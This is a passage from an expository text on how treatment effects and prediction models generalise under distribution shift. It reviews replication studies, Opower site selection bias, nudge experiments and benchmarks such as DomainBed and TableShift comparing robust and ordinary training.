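Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied mainly treatment effects in *Beyond Reweighting*. They used data from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments as closely as possible, with 680 experiments at 65 sites on 25 hypotheses. For every pair of sites, they predicted one site's estimate using only its participants' characteristics and the full data from the other site.

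After correction for characteristics such as age, gender and education, the 95% prediction intervals still contained the second site's estimate less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals calculated without accounting for the differences between sites. Jin and colleagues also cite Lu and others' study of welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

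However, the size of the characteristic shift helped to predict the size of the outcome shift. Jin and colleagues measure the characteristic shift by taking the difference between the two sites' averages for each characteristic, in standard deviations, and then the root mean square of these differences. They measure the outcome shift by taking the change in the average effect that characteristics leave unexplained and dividing it by the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the individual scores (the scores Γᵢ used earlier to turn welfare maximisation into classification). The outcome measure seldom exceeded the characteristic measure. Intervals based on the assumption that it never did reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals based on the worst case in a KL set also reached this coverage but were much wider.

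Even the narrower intervals allow large shifts. Suppose half the participants receive treatment, outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two sites' characteristics differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 2, so the average effect could shift by up to 0.4. An agency whose trial found an effect of 0.3 could not be sure of any benefit at the second site.

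Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of random shifts. They divide the training population into many small groups of equal size, multiply each group's share by an independent random number, and rescale the shares to add up to one. Recorded and unrecorded characteristics then shift by similar amounts, so the shift in the recorded ones indicates how far the others have shifted. Part of the observed pattern also comes from sampling error, which affects both measures.

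Under this model, a random shift leaves each group's expected share the same as in training, so a rule's expected welfare in the target population equals its welfare in the training population. The rule that is best in training therefore also has the highest expected welfare after the shift, and showing this takes no worst-case argument.

Whether real shifts are random in this sense depends on how the sites came to be included. Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like these projects, where researchers tried to keep everything the same. Their claim may not hold if, for example, one study recruits university students and the next middle-aged people.

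### Treatment effects at later sites and dates

Sites that try a programme first are often those where it works best. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) analysed 111 randomised trials involving 8.6 million American households. The trials tested a programme in which the company Opower posts households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting for differences in household characteristics.

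The predictions overstated savings by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of energy use. For comparison, press reports based on the early sites put the savings at about 2%. In a national programme, the error would equal electricity worth $560 million to $920 million.

Allcott found several reasons why the programme's effects shrank as it expanded. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted it earlier, and their customers responded more. For-profit utilities tended to join later and had smaller effects. Many utilities also began with households that used a lot of energy, then added others that had less to save.

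A shift in a predictable direction calls for a different response from a random one. An agency that expects effects to be about half a point lower at later sites can subtract half a point from every estimated effect before maximising welfare. The transport theorem still applies to the adjusted population, but the best rule may change, because some households' expected savings may now be too small to justify the cost of a report.

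Allcott also describes a medical case in which such a shift may have reversed the right decision. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation for hardening of the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low mortality. After the trials found the operation relatively effective, its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later found higher mortality at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. This resembles the earlier example in which only treated outcomes can shift, because the hospital affects the results of surgery much more than the results of taking a pill.

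Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, compared studies of 20 types of development programme and also found large differences in effects within the same type. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after allowing for sample size. A programme is therefore likely to do worse after a government agency takes it over from researchers than it did in the trial.

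Effects can also grow. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two experiments that used emails and text messages to remind New York community college students to renew their financial aid applications.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 25,167 | 40,638 |
| Colleges | 3 | 5 |
| Filed on time without reminders | 37% | 38% |
| Filed on time with reminders | 43% | 50% |
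| Estimated effect, points | 6.4 | 12.1 |

The effect nearly doubled, while the filing rate without reminders rose by only one percentage point. An agency that based its radius on the change in untreated outcomes would have made it far too small. The 5.7-point increase in the effect is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But besides taking place in a different year, the second experiment covered more colleges and used two versions of the messages.

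Athey and colleagues also estimated what a targeting rule would achieve if the colleges could contact only half the students. In the 2017 data, their preferred rule gained 4.8 points, about 75% of the benefit of contacting everyone, while contacting a random half would gain 3.2. Each student's chance of being contacted differs by one half between the rule and the random choice, so an outcome shift changes the 1.6-point gap by at most half the size of the shift. The rule is therefore certain to stay ahead for shifts of up to 3.2 points. If the mix of students was the same in both years, the actual shift was at least 5.7 points, so the rule's lead is no longer guaranteed. However, if the effect rose equally for all students, the lead did not change.

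In their study, contacting the students least likely to file did very badly, because reminders worked better on students with intermediate or high chances of filing. A model can therefore predict filing accurately in every year and still lead to a poor treatment rule, so evidence about prediction models does not transfer directly to treatment rules.

Direct tests of a rule on a later population are rarer. *Targeting Prospective Customers* (Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis, 2020) used one large field experiment to train seven targeting methods for a retailer's promotions, and a second to test the resulting rules. Methods that modelled customers' responses did best when the training data matched the second setting well, but lost their advantage when characteristics or outcomes had shifted. The study did not test whether a maximin rule would have done better.

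### Ordinary and robust training on measured shifts

The best-known early comparison for prediction models is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced a set of tests called DomainBed. They used seven image datasets, each drawn from several sources, and trained models on some sources and tested them on another. Carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation did as well as the specialised methods of the time.

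Later work by Cai and colleagues has helped to explain such results. They studied models trained to classify land use in satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One specialised method, which learns features that look alike in both periods, reduced the loss due to shifts in the features. But the relation between features and labels became less stable, and overall the method did no better than ordinary training.

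Newer benchmarks use tables of personal data, which are closer to what an agency has. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 tasks in areas such as health, education and finance, and 19 types of model. Accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy after it. Together with the change in how common each label was, accuracy before the shift explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after it. This looks more favourable to ordinary training than the weak relations in Liu and colleagues' table, but a high correlation across many tasks can arise simply because some tasks are easier than others in both populations. Comparisons within one pair of populations are more informative for an analyst, who has to choose between models for a single task.

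Liu and colleagues compared ordinary methods with several robust ones, including methods that minimise worst-case risk under a limit on the Pearson divergence or protect the worst-off share of the data. The robust methods did well in three of the seven pairs and poorly in the others. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six of the seven. Their accuracy fell as much as that of other models, and they did better in the target population mainly because they were more accurate to begin with.

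That comparison did not isolate the effect of robust training, because the worst-case methods used neural networks while many of the methods they were compared with used trees. In an August 2025 revision, Liu and colleagues extended the tests to 45 methods, eight datasets and 172 pairs, with about 90,000 configurations. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. Model type and the tuning of settings mattered more than the choice of shift set or its radius.

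Methods that predict only from the causes of an outcome, assuming that their relation to it is stable, have not done better. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) examined many tabular datasets and found no way to use such methods to improve accuracy in new populations. It attributes this to such datasets rarely meeting the assumptions behind the theory.

So the verdict on ordinary training has changed little since 2020, but the evidence now covers outcome shifts as well as changes in images. That evidence comes only from shifts that happened to occur, and a handful of states or years will rarely include a population close to the worst one in a shift set. The ties show that robust training seldom does better than ordinary training in typical cases, but an agency that could not tolerate one very bad outcome may still want it.

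Data from the target population helped more reliably. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings using a sample of labelled target data, both the robust methods and the tree ensembles improved substantially. An agency with a new training programme would have to wait for such data before it could choose settings this way.

### Uniform and concentrated shifts

Whether an outcome shift of a given size changes which of two rules is better depends on how it affects the people the rules treat differently. In Kitagawa and Tetenov's job-training estimates, the best rule based on a linear score gained $25 more per applicant, after costs, than the best rule based on a pair of thresholds. The linear rule also treated a larger share of applicants, by 7 percentage points, so if the effect of training fell by the same amount for everyone, it would reduce that rule's gain more.

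| Shift | Size at which the thresholds overtake the linear score |
|---|---|
| Equal fall in earnings with and without training | Never |
| Equal fall in the effect of training for everyone | About $360 |
| Changes only among people the two rules treat differently | Just over $25 on average |

Measured shifts can be concentrated in particular groups of people. Liu and colleagues fitted separate models to two populations, then used a shallow decision tree to find the people for whom the models disagreed most. For California and Puerto Rico, these people were mainly college graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Such jobs often depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency to the data, the fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it made no significant difference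 for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

The census data show shifts in income, not in the effect of a treatment, so they don't show whether graduates in Puerto Rico would also respond differently to a training course. The averages in the energy and student-aid trials don't show how individual responses changed, because an average effect can halve or double when everyone's response changes by the same amount or when a few people's responses change a lot.

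Knowing where a shift is concentrated makes it possible to correct it with less new data. Liu and colleagues added 250 Puerto Ricans to the Californian training data, and accuracy improved more when they chose people from the group with the largest shift than when they chose at random. An agency choosing between two treatment rules can narrow its data collection further, because a trial in the target population needs to include only the people whom the two rules would treat differently.
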